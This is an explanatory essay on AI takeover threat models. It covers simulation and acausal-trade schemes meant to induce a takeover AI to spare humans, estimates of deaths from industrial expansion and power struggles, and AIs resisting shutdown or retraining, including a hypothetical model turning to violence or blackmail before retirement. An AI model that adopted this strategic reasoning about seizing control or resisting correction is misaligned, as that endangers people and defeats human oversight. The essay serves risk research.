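An AI that cares nothing for humans might still spare them if somebody else paid it to. After a takeover, nobody on Earth would have anything to pay with, so the payment would have to come from elsewhere. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that the payers could be aliens the AI meets in space, civilisations it can never contact, or, if its world is a simulation, whoever is running it. They might not need to offer much, because sparing people would take only a small share of the AI's resources.

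### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson suggested the simulation version on a mailing list in 2007. Suppose that in 2040 somebody builds either a friendly AI or a rogue one that is about to turn Earth into computers to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. Nelson would promise publicly, in advance, that if the friendly AI came first, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI and feed the copy everything the original would have seen. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, Nelson would switch it off before it finished the calculation. If it rewrote itself to be harmless, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

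*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on Nelson's blog, puts numbers on the choice. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One of them would succeed and the other would build a rogue by mistake, but nobody knows which, so they toss a coin to decide who builds it. Each promises that their AI, if friendly, will simulate the rogue the other would have built. Say the rogue scores 1 if it takes over with no regard for people, 0.999 if it takes over but mostly leaves them alone, and 0 if a simulator switches it off for disregarding them. If it assigns probability $q$ to being in the simulation, disregarding people scores $1-q$ on average, so it should leave them alone whenever $q>0.001$.

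The philosopher Adam Elga considered a similar case in 2004, in which a villain called Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson doubted that Elga would give in and admitted that no human would accept this kind of argument, but hoped that an AI might. The same blog lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the question, its programmers might have given it an axiom that its world is real, or its goal might concern only things outside any simulation.

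Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea under the name *anthropic capture*, in which an AI that thinks it may be simulated behaves in ways it expects its simulators to reward. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tells AIs directly that somebody is probably testing their benevolence in a simulation, perhaps one nested inside others.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi worked out a full proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He assumes that some civilisations succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their goals, and that they go on to settle a large part of the universe. They then spend a small fraction of it on the following scheme:

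1. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computers can't manage this, they use real planets with living inhabitants and fake stars overhead.
2. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does.
3. The AI passes if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much smarter or tries to find out whether its world is simulated.
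4. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets a server to run on at best.

An AI that had really taken over would have to consider that it might be in one of these tests. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed, and each of those runs two simulations. For every two civilisations there is then one real AI that has taken over and two simulated ones, so an AI that knew nothing else should put the probability that it is simulated at two in three. Learning more about its world, such as that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared or that its makers have two eyes, needn't change this. If the simulations are good enough, the AI can't tell whether such details are more likely in a real world or a simulated one.

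By sparing Earth, this AI gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it isn't. On average it gains

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times10-\tfrac{1}{3}\times1\approx6.3\ \text{planets}.$$

More generally, let $p$ be the share of civilisations that succeed, $k$ the number of simulations each of them runs, $R$ the reward for passing, and $c$ what a real AI gives up by sparing people. Sparing them is worthwhile if

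$$p\,k\,R>(1-p)\,c.$$

If only one civilisation in a million succeeded, two simulations at ten planets each would be far too little. But each successful civilisation could compensate by offering a little over a million planets in total, a tiny fraction of the billions of galaxies it would own.

As the AI expanded, it would grow more confident that its world was real, because few simulators would bother to simulate so much of a universe. But by then it would have rewritten itself and could no longer change its mind about Earth.

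### Payment without simulations

The number of simulations and the reward appear in the inequality only as a product, so an AI that simply adds up planets has no reason to prefer two simulations with a reward of ten planets each to one with a reward of twenty. Several commenters on Matolcsi's essay concluded that the simulations weren't needed if those offering the reward could predict what the AI would do.

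This would be *acausal trade*, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. The usual setting is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Suppose humanity succeeds in one branch and a paperclip-making AI takes over in another. The successful humans work out which AIs would spare their makers in such a trade, and fill ten planets in their own branch with paperclips. The AI works out that people in other branches are doing this for AIs that spare humans, so it spares the humans in its own branch, even though it will never see the paperclips.

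Matolcsi regards this acausal trade as basically the same as his own proposal, but the two work on different kinds of AI. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would refuse the acausal trade, since nothing it does can affect another branch. But if it might be in a simulation, sparing people might cause somebody to hand over ten planets. This is largely why Matolcsi wants to run the simulations, since he doubts that the first AI to take over will have an ideal theory of decision-making.

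Ordinary trade with aliens needs no unusual reasoning. The AI keeps some humans, or detailed records of them, in case it meets aliens who would pay for them. But Matolcsi argues that any expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because Earth would already have been conquered if such civilisations were more common. If so, the AI would need at least 50 million years to meet one, even if both expanded at nearly the speed of light.

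| Who pays | What the AI must accept |
|---|---|
| A civilisation simulating the AI | Its world may be a simulation, the simulators probably want humans spared, and it should bind itself before checking |
| A civilisation in another branch | Things it will never observe are worth having, it and the payer can predict each other, and its choice can be a reason to expect payment without causing it |
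| Aliens it meets later | It may meet aliens, some of them may want humans or records of humans, and the likely price is worth the storage |

### Can the successful civilisations afford it?

Soares had argued in an earlier essay that no theory of decision-making makes an AI generous. It cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants, and it would cheat a rock with "cooperate" written on it. People who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its promises are in the same position as the rock. Giving back part of what the AI gives them would not make the deal worthwhile for it. If it handed over half the universe and later got back 1% of the whole, it would have 51% instead of everything.

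Matolcsi accepts these points, but they don't defeat his proposal, because his payers already have their own universe and offer more than they ask for. The dispute is therefore about how many such payers exist and how much they would spend.

Successful civilisations would have to pay the AI for more than one planet, because sparing humans may also delay its expansion. At Ord's rate, a year's delay would lose the AI one part in five billion of what it could reach. If aliens 100 million light years away are competing for the same space, the loss is about three parts in a hundred million, by the same geometry. The table shows what share of its universe each successful civilisation would have to pay to compensate for a one-year delay, if all the universes are the same size.

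| Share of civilisations that succeed | No aliens nearby | Aliens 100 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $2\times10^{-10}$ | $3\times10^{-8}$ |
| One in a hundred | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| One in a million | 0.02% | 3% |
| One in a billion | 20% | more than everything it owns |

If half succeed, the payment is easy to find. Suppose the eight billion people in a successful future divide the universe equally. Two of them could cover the first figure with their own shares, and about 250 could cover the second. (Matolcsi's own estimate is 80 people, because he used a slightly lower rate of loss.)

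Soares thinks the share of branches in which humanity succeeds could be astronomically small. Somebody might give humanity a 50% chance only because they don't know the outcome, which may be the same in nearly every branch. If success required 75 quantum coin tosses to all land the right way, it would happen in one branch out of $2^{75}$, or about $4\times10^{22}$. That is about twenty times the number of stars in 20 billion galaxies the size of ours, so the survivors couldn't buy even one star for each branch that failed.

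In the discussion of the essay, Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that small chance events have more influence than this. Quantum randomness affects which children are born. If one researcher's career lowers the risk by one part in ten billion, then a single lucky event before that researcher's birth lowered it by far more than one part in $2^{75}$. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over fifty years, but thought the outcome was much more fixed over the last few of those years. He had also meant the figure as the point at which a trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate.

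The reply seems right about branches that split off decades ago. But their inhabitants would mostly be different people. They would have less reason to care about this particular humanity, and they would have many other failed populations to rescue.

Greenblatt answers by bringing in aliens as well. For example, three planets might each face a 50% chance of an AI takeover, with inhabitants who would all give up a thousandth of their future wealth to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that avoids a takeover will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. If the outcomes are independent, a planet's inhabitants are killed only if AIs take over all three planets, so their risk falls from one in two to one in eight. If all three planets always share the same outcome, the risk stays at one in two.

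Soares expects the failures to be strongly correlated, and doubts that competent civilisations would join an insurance pool with incompetent ones. He compares this to selling cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, which no insurer would do. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to sign up at the age of ten, before the first cigarette. Civilisations can't sign anything in advance, so the arrangement depends on the successful ones honouring a deal they would have made before they knew they would succeed.

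Some winners might refuse to pay, because anyone who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe loses by giving up ten planets to save one. Soares suspects that a successful humanity would have better uses for the planets. People today also can't bind their descendants. One critic compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's promise to spend all their adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that a child who solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of that wealth would probably keep the promise. His answer is persuasive for the top rows of the table but much less so for the bottom rows. He later promised only to support the scheme if nobody finds a serious new argument against it.

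### Paying the right AI

The successful humans would not know which AI had killed their counterparts. It might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks, or any of an enormous number of other things. If there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible sets of goals, no civilisation could pay every possible AI.

Matolcsi answers that no single civilisation has to pay every kind of AI. Each civilisation picks one kind at random, and those in different branches pick different kinds. If there are $N$ equally common kinds of AI, each kind accounts for $1/N$ of the real takeovers and receives $1/N$ of the payments. Both sides of the inequality are divided by $N$, so the size of $N$ doesn't matter.

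That works only if the payers choose among AIs that really arise. Soares compared their task to guessing the positions of the molecules in a room full of gas that was once squeezed into a corner. A plausible arrangement is easy to guess, but almost none of them would send the gas back into the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the payers might imagine AIs that seem plausible but exist in almost no branch. If they spread their payments over $2^{50}$ times too many kinds of AI, only about one part in $10^{15}$ would go to real ones.

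Matolcsi offered Soares a \$100 bet on the question, to be decided by a panel of judges. While they were working out the terms, he persuaded Soares that this objection failed. A successful civilisation could watch for real species in its own territory that were about to launch a dangerous AI, and use those AIs as its sample. Even with a poorer sample, an AI that can't tell simulation from reality would gain by accepting the deal. Soares wrote that the objection had been "straightforwardly incorrect", but did not accept that humanity could therefore expect a good outcome. If the payers are nearby aliens, they don't need to hide and run a test. They could buy any survivors from the AI, and what happened to those survivors would depend on what the aliens wanted.

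### AIs that would refuse or wait

The number of simulations would make no difference to some AIs. Suppose one civilisation in a billion succeeds and each of those runs a trillion simulations. Simulated AIs would then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. Even so, an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in reality would never hand over its whole universe, because the successful civilisations together own only a billionth as much as the failed ones. Soares raised this objection to Matolcsi's proposal, then withdrew it when he realised that the proposal asks for only one planet.

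An AI that cares only about the *base world*, the one that nobody is simulating, can still be paid, because the ten planets are in it. The offer fails if the AI cares about nothing except its own surroundings, and cares about those only if they are real. Such an AI would have nothing to gain or lose in a simulation, so it would always act as though its world were real.

The number of copies would matter to an AI that cares about its own experiences, but Soares thinks such an AI would treat the offer as a threat. If the simulators create copies just to make them suffer for disobedience, an AI that gives in encourages more such threats, so a sensible one ignores them. Nelson's promise to switch the copy off is open to this objection. Matolcsi tries to avoid it by ensuring that every simulated AI, including those that fail, ends up glad to have existed.

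The AI could also spare people until it was clever enough to work out whether anyone would pay it to do so. Matolcsi's rules count this as failing the test, but a real AI might risk it. Waiting would still help people at first. Greenblatt pointed out that most of what an AI gives up by sparing humans comes early, while it is building its first industry. By the time it was much smarter, it would already have borne most of that loss and would gain little by killing people. The danger is that it would scan people's brains, kill them, and keep only the scans while it decided.

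A more basic weakness of the simulation version is that the AI must act on an abstract argument during or just after a takeover, when it has the least time to think. Matolcsi considers it quite plausible that the AI would dismiss the simulators as imaginary and carry on, as nearly all humans do. He also expects that an AI in a hurry would kill many people to win, even if it meant to spare the rest.

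### Rival buyers and stored minds

An AI that had taken over could make the opposite offer by simulating young AIs and rewarding the ones that ignored humans. The simulations would probably take few of its resources, but it would also have to offer more than the humans. Matolcsi argues that an AI that wants only paperclips would give up at most one planet to have another turned into paperclips, whereas some humans would give up ten planets, or even a galaxy, to save Earth.

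This is a good answer to rivals that want Earth for its matter, but some might want something from humans in particular. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says somebody might pay the AI to harm people as part of a threat, but considers this unlikely. There may also be many simulators with unrelated wishes. One commenter suggested that if crows had built a successful AI in some other branch, their descendants might pay humans to treat crows well. Matolcsi thought those descendants would care much less than people who remembered fearing for their own families. If the AI can't tell which simulators are most likely, it may ignore them all.

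Aliens who want humans may not need living ones. The AI could scan everyone's brain, kill them, and store the scans until a buyer appeared, perhaps 50 million years later. The buyer might want the scans as historical records or research material and never run them. Greenblatt noted that copying a scan takes almost no resources, so a kind buyer wouldn't have to outbid the others. For the same reason, a kind buyer couldn't stop the AI from selling more copies to somebody cruel.

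Soares therefore thinks it fair to say that the AI "kills us all" even if it later sells the scans. A distant civilisation that wanted these people to live again could also simulate them itself without paying the AI, which would then have no reason to spare the originals.

Payers who care about the original humans would have to make payment depend on those humans' survival. Matolcsi would pay the full ten planets only if the AI left humans alone on Earth, and would deduct for each person killed in the takeover. He would pay two planets for a smaller population that remained free, and no more than two for uploads, provided they were being run and had experiences like those of the people they replaced. An AI indifferent to humans would choose whichever option used the fewest resources among those the payers accepted, so if they accepted stored scans, nobody would live on.

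## Deaths in a struggle for control, and estimates of the total

An AI that has won a struggle for control might spare people because of payment, trade or slight concern for them. Before it wins, it might kill people because they could stop it, even if it had no use for their land, sunlight or bodies.

A motive strong enough to save people from an AI's factories may be far too weak here. Suppose an AI would give up a share $w$ of its resources to keep humanity alive. Let $q_k$ be its chance of ending up in secure control if it kills most people, and $q_s$ its chance if it doesn't. Control is worth nearly everything to the AI, so it kills when

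$$q_k-q_s>w.$$

If $w$ is a billionth, a one-in-a-million improvement in the AI's odds of taking control outweighs its motive to spare humans by a factor of a thousand. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also concludes, without the algebra, that only an AI with human survival among its main aims would accept much extra risk for it. So a lot depends on whether killing people would improve an AI's odds at all.

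### What people could still do to an AI

One reason Soares gives for an AI to kill people is that they might build a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he adds that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them all closely enough to catch every attempt, especially when they are trying to avoid detection.

One reply is that the AI could destroy computers and chip factories but leave people alive. Humans are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago, and without industry they would not build another AI for a very long time. But most people depend on global supply chains for food, so billions might die anyway.

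The other reply is that guards would use few resources. This is true for a mature AI, but less so for a new one. On the earlier figures for today's chips, a guard with the computing power of a human brain would need between 10 kW and 1 MW, so one guard for each person would need at least 83 TW, over four times the world's present energy use. A new AI would have to use fewer guards and concentrate them on chip factories, power stations and the people who understand them. It would also be less able than a mature AI to survive a mistake.

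Christiano makes the same distinction between weak and strong AIs. He thinks even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion by spending far less than a trillionth of its resources. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat, or it might have no way to be sure they won't cause trouble except by killing them.

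How long an AI can wait could also affect whether it uses violence. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll from December 2025, noted that companies usually retire a model within a year or so. A model that expects this might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, and so resort to violence or blackmail. One that had escaped its developer's control could wait until it was strong enough to need neither. The hurried attempt would be more likely to fail, and its failure might warn people.

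### Why both sides might strike first

Fighting could break out even if neither side wanted it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats the contest as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. An AI company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its own if it can get one whose goals overlap 80%. The AI has reason to resist, because being switched off or retrained would stop it from pursuing its goals. Its resistance gives people, including governments, more reason to shut it down.

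In a hypothetical example, each side scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side scores one point more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and score 1 instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening a misaligned AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off would not be credible, since people could break it later. A treaty against destroying each other would not work either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue over the breach. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides gain from many small deals and would lose those gains in a war.

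In the example, trade that adds 2 points to peace raises it to 5 for each side, and attacking a peaceful opponent is no longer the better choice. Attacking is still the better response to an opponent who attacks, so peace depends on each side believing that the other will hold back. The proposal also assumes that people have something to sell to the AI. That is doubtful for a mature AI, which could probably replace human workers with machines, but an early AI might need human labour for years. Trade would therefore be most valuable to the AI early on, which is also about when people would pose the greatest threat to it.

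### Would killing improve the odds?

Killing people also provokes the survivors. Greenblatt argues that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, that their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and that the same reasoning should apply to AIs. There is some evidence for the first claim. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved any deaths.

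De Bruin also found that coups led by senior officers were less violent than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups against military regimes were less violent than those against civilian dictators, partly because military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and tend to fare better after losing power. If this carries over, an AI would meet less resistance from people who could see that they had lost and expected to live tolerably afterwards than from people who thought they could beat it or expected it to kill them.

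Critics of Greenblatt's comparison reply that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule. Greenblatt points to countries whose wealth is mostly minerals, where a ruler needs few citizens. One critic answered that even there, mass murder brings sanctions that stop the ruler from selling the minerals, whereas an AI doesn't need to sell anything. A coup is also a fight against a government, and most people can stay out of it. An AI takeover threatens everyone, which makes it more like a foreign conquest, and conquests have often been much bloodier than coups.

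Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI may gain little by killing people at any stage of a takeover. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI builds up its power gradually and kills people only at the end, when their deaths make almost no difference to its hold on power. Killing them earlier would have risked a stronger response. Even if killing 30% of humanity would help an AI, killing 90% may not help it more.

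None of this is much protection if many AIs go rogue. If each of ten AIs has an independent 5% chance of being in a position where mass killing would help it, the chance that at least one is in that position is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Some takeover attempts would fail, and those could also kill many people.

### Wars between AIs

Christiano thinks a conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that controls everything loses very little by waiting a few days while people get to safety, but an AI with a rival may lose most of the resources to it by waiting that long.

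How much an AI loses by pausing depends on how fast industry is growing. If industry doubles every $T$ days, an AI that pauses for $d$ days while its rival carries on ends up with $2^{-d/T}$ times the rival's industry. A month's pause leaves it with 6% less industry than its rival if industry doubles yearly, and half as much if industry doubles monthly. If industry doubles weekly, the AI is left with only a twentieth as much and has probably lost the war.

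Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't foresee long fights over resources. Others think several AIs would negotiate a division of the universe without including humanity. Peace between AIs would still be safer for people than war, because an AI that cared slightly about humans would be freer to act on that concern. War wouldn't necessarily distract the AIs from conquest, since European colonial powers fought one another constantly while they took over other people's land.

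### Who would be at risk first

If an AI killed only those who threatened it, the first victims would probably be the few people able to switch it off, fight it or build a competitor. They include AI researchers, chip engineers, soldiers and political leaders. Damage to power, transport and medicine would put far more people at risk, especially in cities and in countries that import their food.

Some people would be safer for a while. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might avoid killing to keep human allies during a transition, and it would also need people to run whatever it couldn't yet automate. The survivors of a war between people and AIs might therefore include many who had worked for the winner. People in remote places who grow their own food would also have a chance of surviving the war, but they would then have to survive the industrial expansion.

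### Rebuilding Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Greenblatt combined these dangers with the risk from industrial expansion and guessed that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt called the notes "pretty low-effort", but they set out the reasoning behind the estimate.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because they are paid to. Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at 20%, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. That leaves a $0.85\times0.8=68\%$ chance that people are safe from the factories. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a strong motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from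 20% to about 15% and raises the chance of safety to 72%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which brings the remaining danger to about 25%, including the 15% chance of extinction.

The 15% figure is also the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to spare humans, which is probably not a coincidence. Greenblatt thinks that such AIs would kill everyone, whereas AIs with a motive too weak to save everyone might still leave some people alive.

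The next table adds the other two causes. The last column is calculated from Greenblatt's figures, assuming that about 70% of people die when an AI actively wants to harm them but doesn't kill everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share killed if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 16% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 3% |
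| The takeover itself | 5% | 21% |
| All three together | 22–24% | 36% |

Greenblatt rounds the bottom row to 25% and 35%, which gives expected deaths of

$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51,$$

or about half of humanity. In the cases where humanity survives, the struggle for control kills more people than the factories do.

The result depends heavily on the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about humans or be compensated for sparing them. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put that chance at no more than 10–15%, with most of it coming from possible trade with aliens and only about one percentage point from preferences an AI picks up in training. Using 10–15% and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the chance of extinction from under 25% to between 86% and 91%. Doubling only the risk of extinction from the takeover itself, from 5% to 10%, adds about four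 percentage points to the original estimate.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs care enough of their own accord at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough reason at 75%, provided that they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 84%, close to the original 85%. But Greenblatt agrees that they are linked, since a universe where kindness is rare would have fewer kind AIs and fewer kind trading partners. That link lowers the figure, and the two conditions on trade lower it further.

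Greenblatt now thinks there is perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something about as bad, and a 25% chance of an outcome that amounts to extinction. If that 25% replaces the earlier 15% for industrial expansion, the total chance of extinction rises to about 32% and expected deaths become about 57% of humanity.

These estimates have gone both up and down, so a ten-point gap between two of them means very little. In 2023, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people and a one in three chance that it would kill everyone, then lowered the first figure to 20%.

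### Why another forecast reaches 89%

A critic of Greenblatt's estimate argued in 2026 that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, because outcomes in which AIs kill about half of humanity are very unlikely. In the critic's view, people who saw the oceans warming would fight desperately, and would either beat the AI early or force it to exterminate them. Societies also tend to hold together until their defences fail and then collapse suddenly. In a pandemic, for example, deaths can jump when the hospitals fill up.

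The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill about half the passengers. Likewise, a superintelligence able to kill billions would probably have far more power than it needed to kill everyone. The critic adds that rogue AIs may not be rational. Current models often misbehave when they slip into a deluded or malicious persona, and a rogue AI in such a persona might kill people even at great risk to itself.

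The point about resistance is a good objection to any story in which people quietly let an AI ruin the planet while they can still stop it. The airliner comparison is weaker, because everyone on an aircraft suffers the same crash, while eight billion people live in very different places and some depend much less than others on the systems that would fail. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which would be a middle outcome.

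Much of the gap between 50% and 89% may come from which futures count as takeovers. The critic's forecast covers all futures, with or without a takeover:

- In 29%, AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.
- In 8%, it kills between 1% and 99% of people.
- In 63%, it kills fewer than 1%.

One gets 89% by counting only the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that about half of humanity dies in the second:

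$$\frac{29+0.5\times8}{29+8}\approx0.89.$$

That excludes takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If 29 of the 63 points were bloodless takeovers, the forecast would give expected deaths of 50%, matching Greenblatt's. So the disagreement may be more about whether an AI could take over without killing many people than about how dangerous AI is.

In 2023, Christiano gave an estimate close to Greenblatt's total, but for different reasons. He thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%. He thought the main causes would be wars between AIs, weak AIs fighting humans, and AIs with unusual preferences, such as a wish to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. He considered each of these more likely than simple indifference. Greenblatt gives more weight to industrial expansion.

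### What counts as dead

Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if they are uploaded against their wishes, if their upload is paused and never run, or if their brain is rewired until they are effectively a different person. He would not count it as extinction if humanity chose to end itself while fully informed and able to continue.

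Because the definition uses a 300-year window, an AI that let everyone live out their lives but prevented births would count as causing extinction. Greenblatt's 2023 estimate excluded AIs that let people live a normal lifespan and then ended human civilisation, as well as AIs that froze people's brains and later revived them.

| Outcome | Greenblatt (2025) | Soares | The 2026 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
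| A few thousand people live in a sealed habitat | Most people dead, but not extinction | Not discussed | Grouped with extinction |
| Running uploads that people accept on reflection | Alive | Has called the sale of stored scans death | Not discussed |
| An AI replaces people with an improved imitation | Dead | Dead | Not discussed |
| Everyone lives on Earth without any power | Alive | Alive, but very unlikely | Alive |

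Greenblatt said that counting unwanted uploads as deaths hardly changes the numbers, because keeping people physically alive would take the AI only slightly more resources. But Greenblatt also said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction was a large part of the later, more pessimistic revision, so the definition may matter more than it first seemed to.

### What humans did to other species

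One can look at what happened to other species when a more capable one arrived, instead of guessing at an AI's motives. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, found that about 50% of species and 67% of genera (groups of related species) of very large land animals died out shortly after humans reached them. On current trends, about 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within a century.

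Freitas-Groff then lowers these figures because other clever animals did no such damage. Spreading the 50% over the eight species of great ape gives about 6%, and spreading it over 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. The weighted average for the first fifty years, which also includes the effects of invasive mammals on birds, is 6.7%. Adding other comparisons, such as past inventions and product defects, gives an average chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method.

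These averages mostly reflect whether a clever newcomer takes over at all, not what happens afterwards, because they divide by the number of ape species, and gorillas and chimpanzees never took over the world. The undivided figures of 16% to 67% are a better guide to what happens after a takeover, since humans are the only species on the list that took over. Those figures are more consistent with Greenblatt's 25% than with near-certain extinction. But they come from a single case, and humans have never needed all of Earth's sunlight or tried to build on every hectare.

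### Recent polls

Most surveys combine the chance of a takeover with the number of deaths that would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June how likely it was that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant, and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

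People who work on AI risk are more worried. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that 59 attendees at a February conference on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of either extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not separate the two outcomes, but one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of the deaths that would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's estimates gives about a 9% chance of extinction and expected deaths of about 17% of humanity.

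Only *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked about the two outcomes separately. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life, with a median of 15%. Between five and seven estimated the chance of humans losing power without mass loss of life, and their median was also 15%. Taken at face value, about half of the bad outcomes would involve mass loss of life, but there were too few answers to settle this. About 80% of the 21 people who answered another question in the poll did not count a loss of power as "doom".
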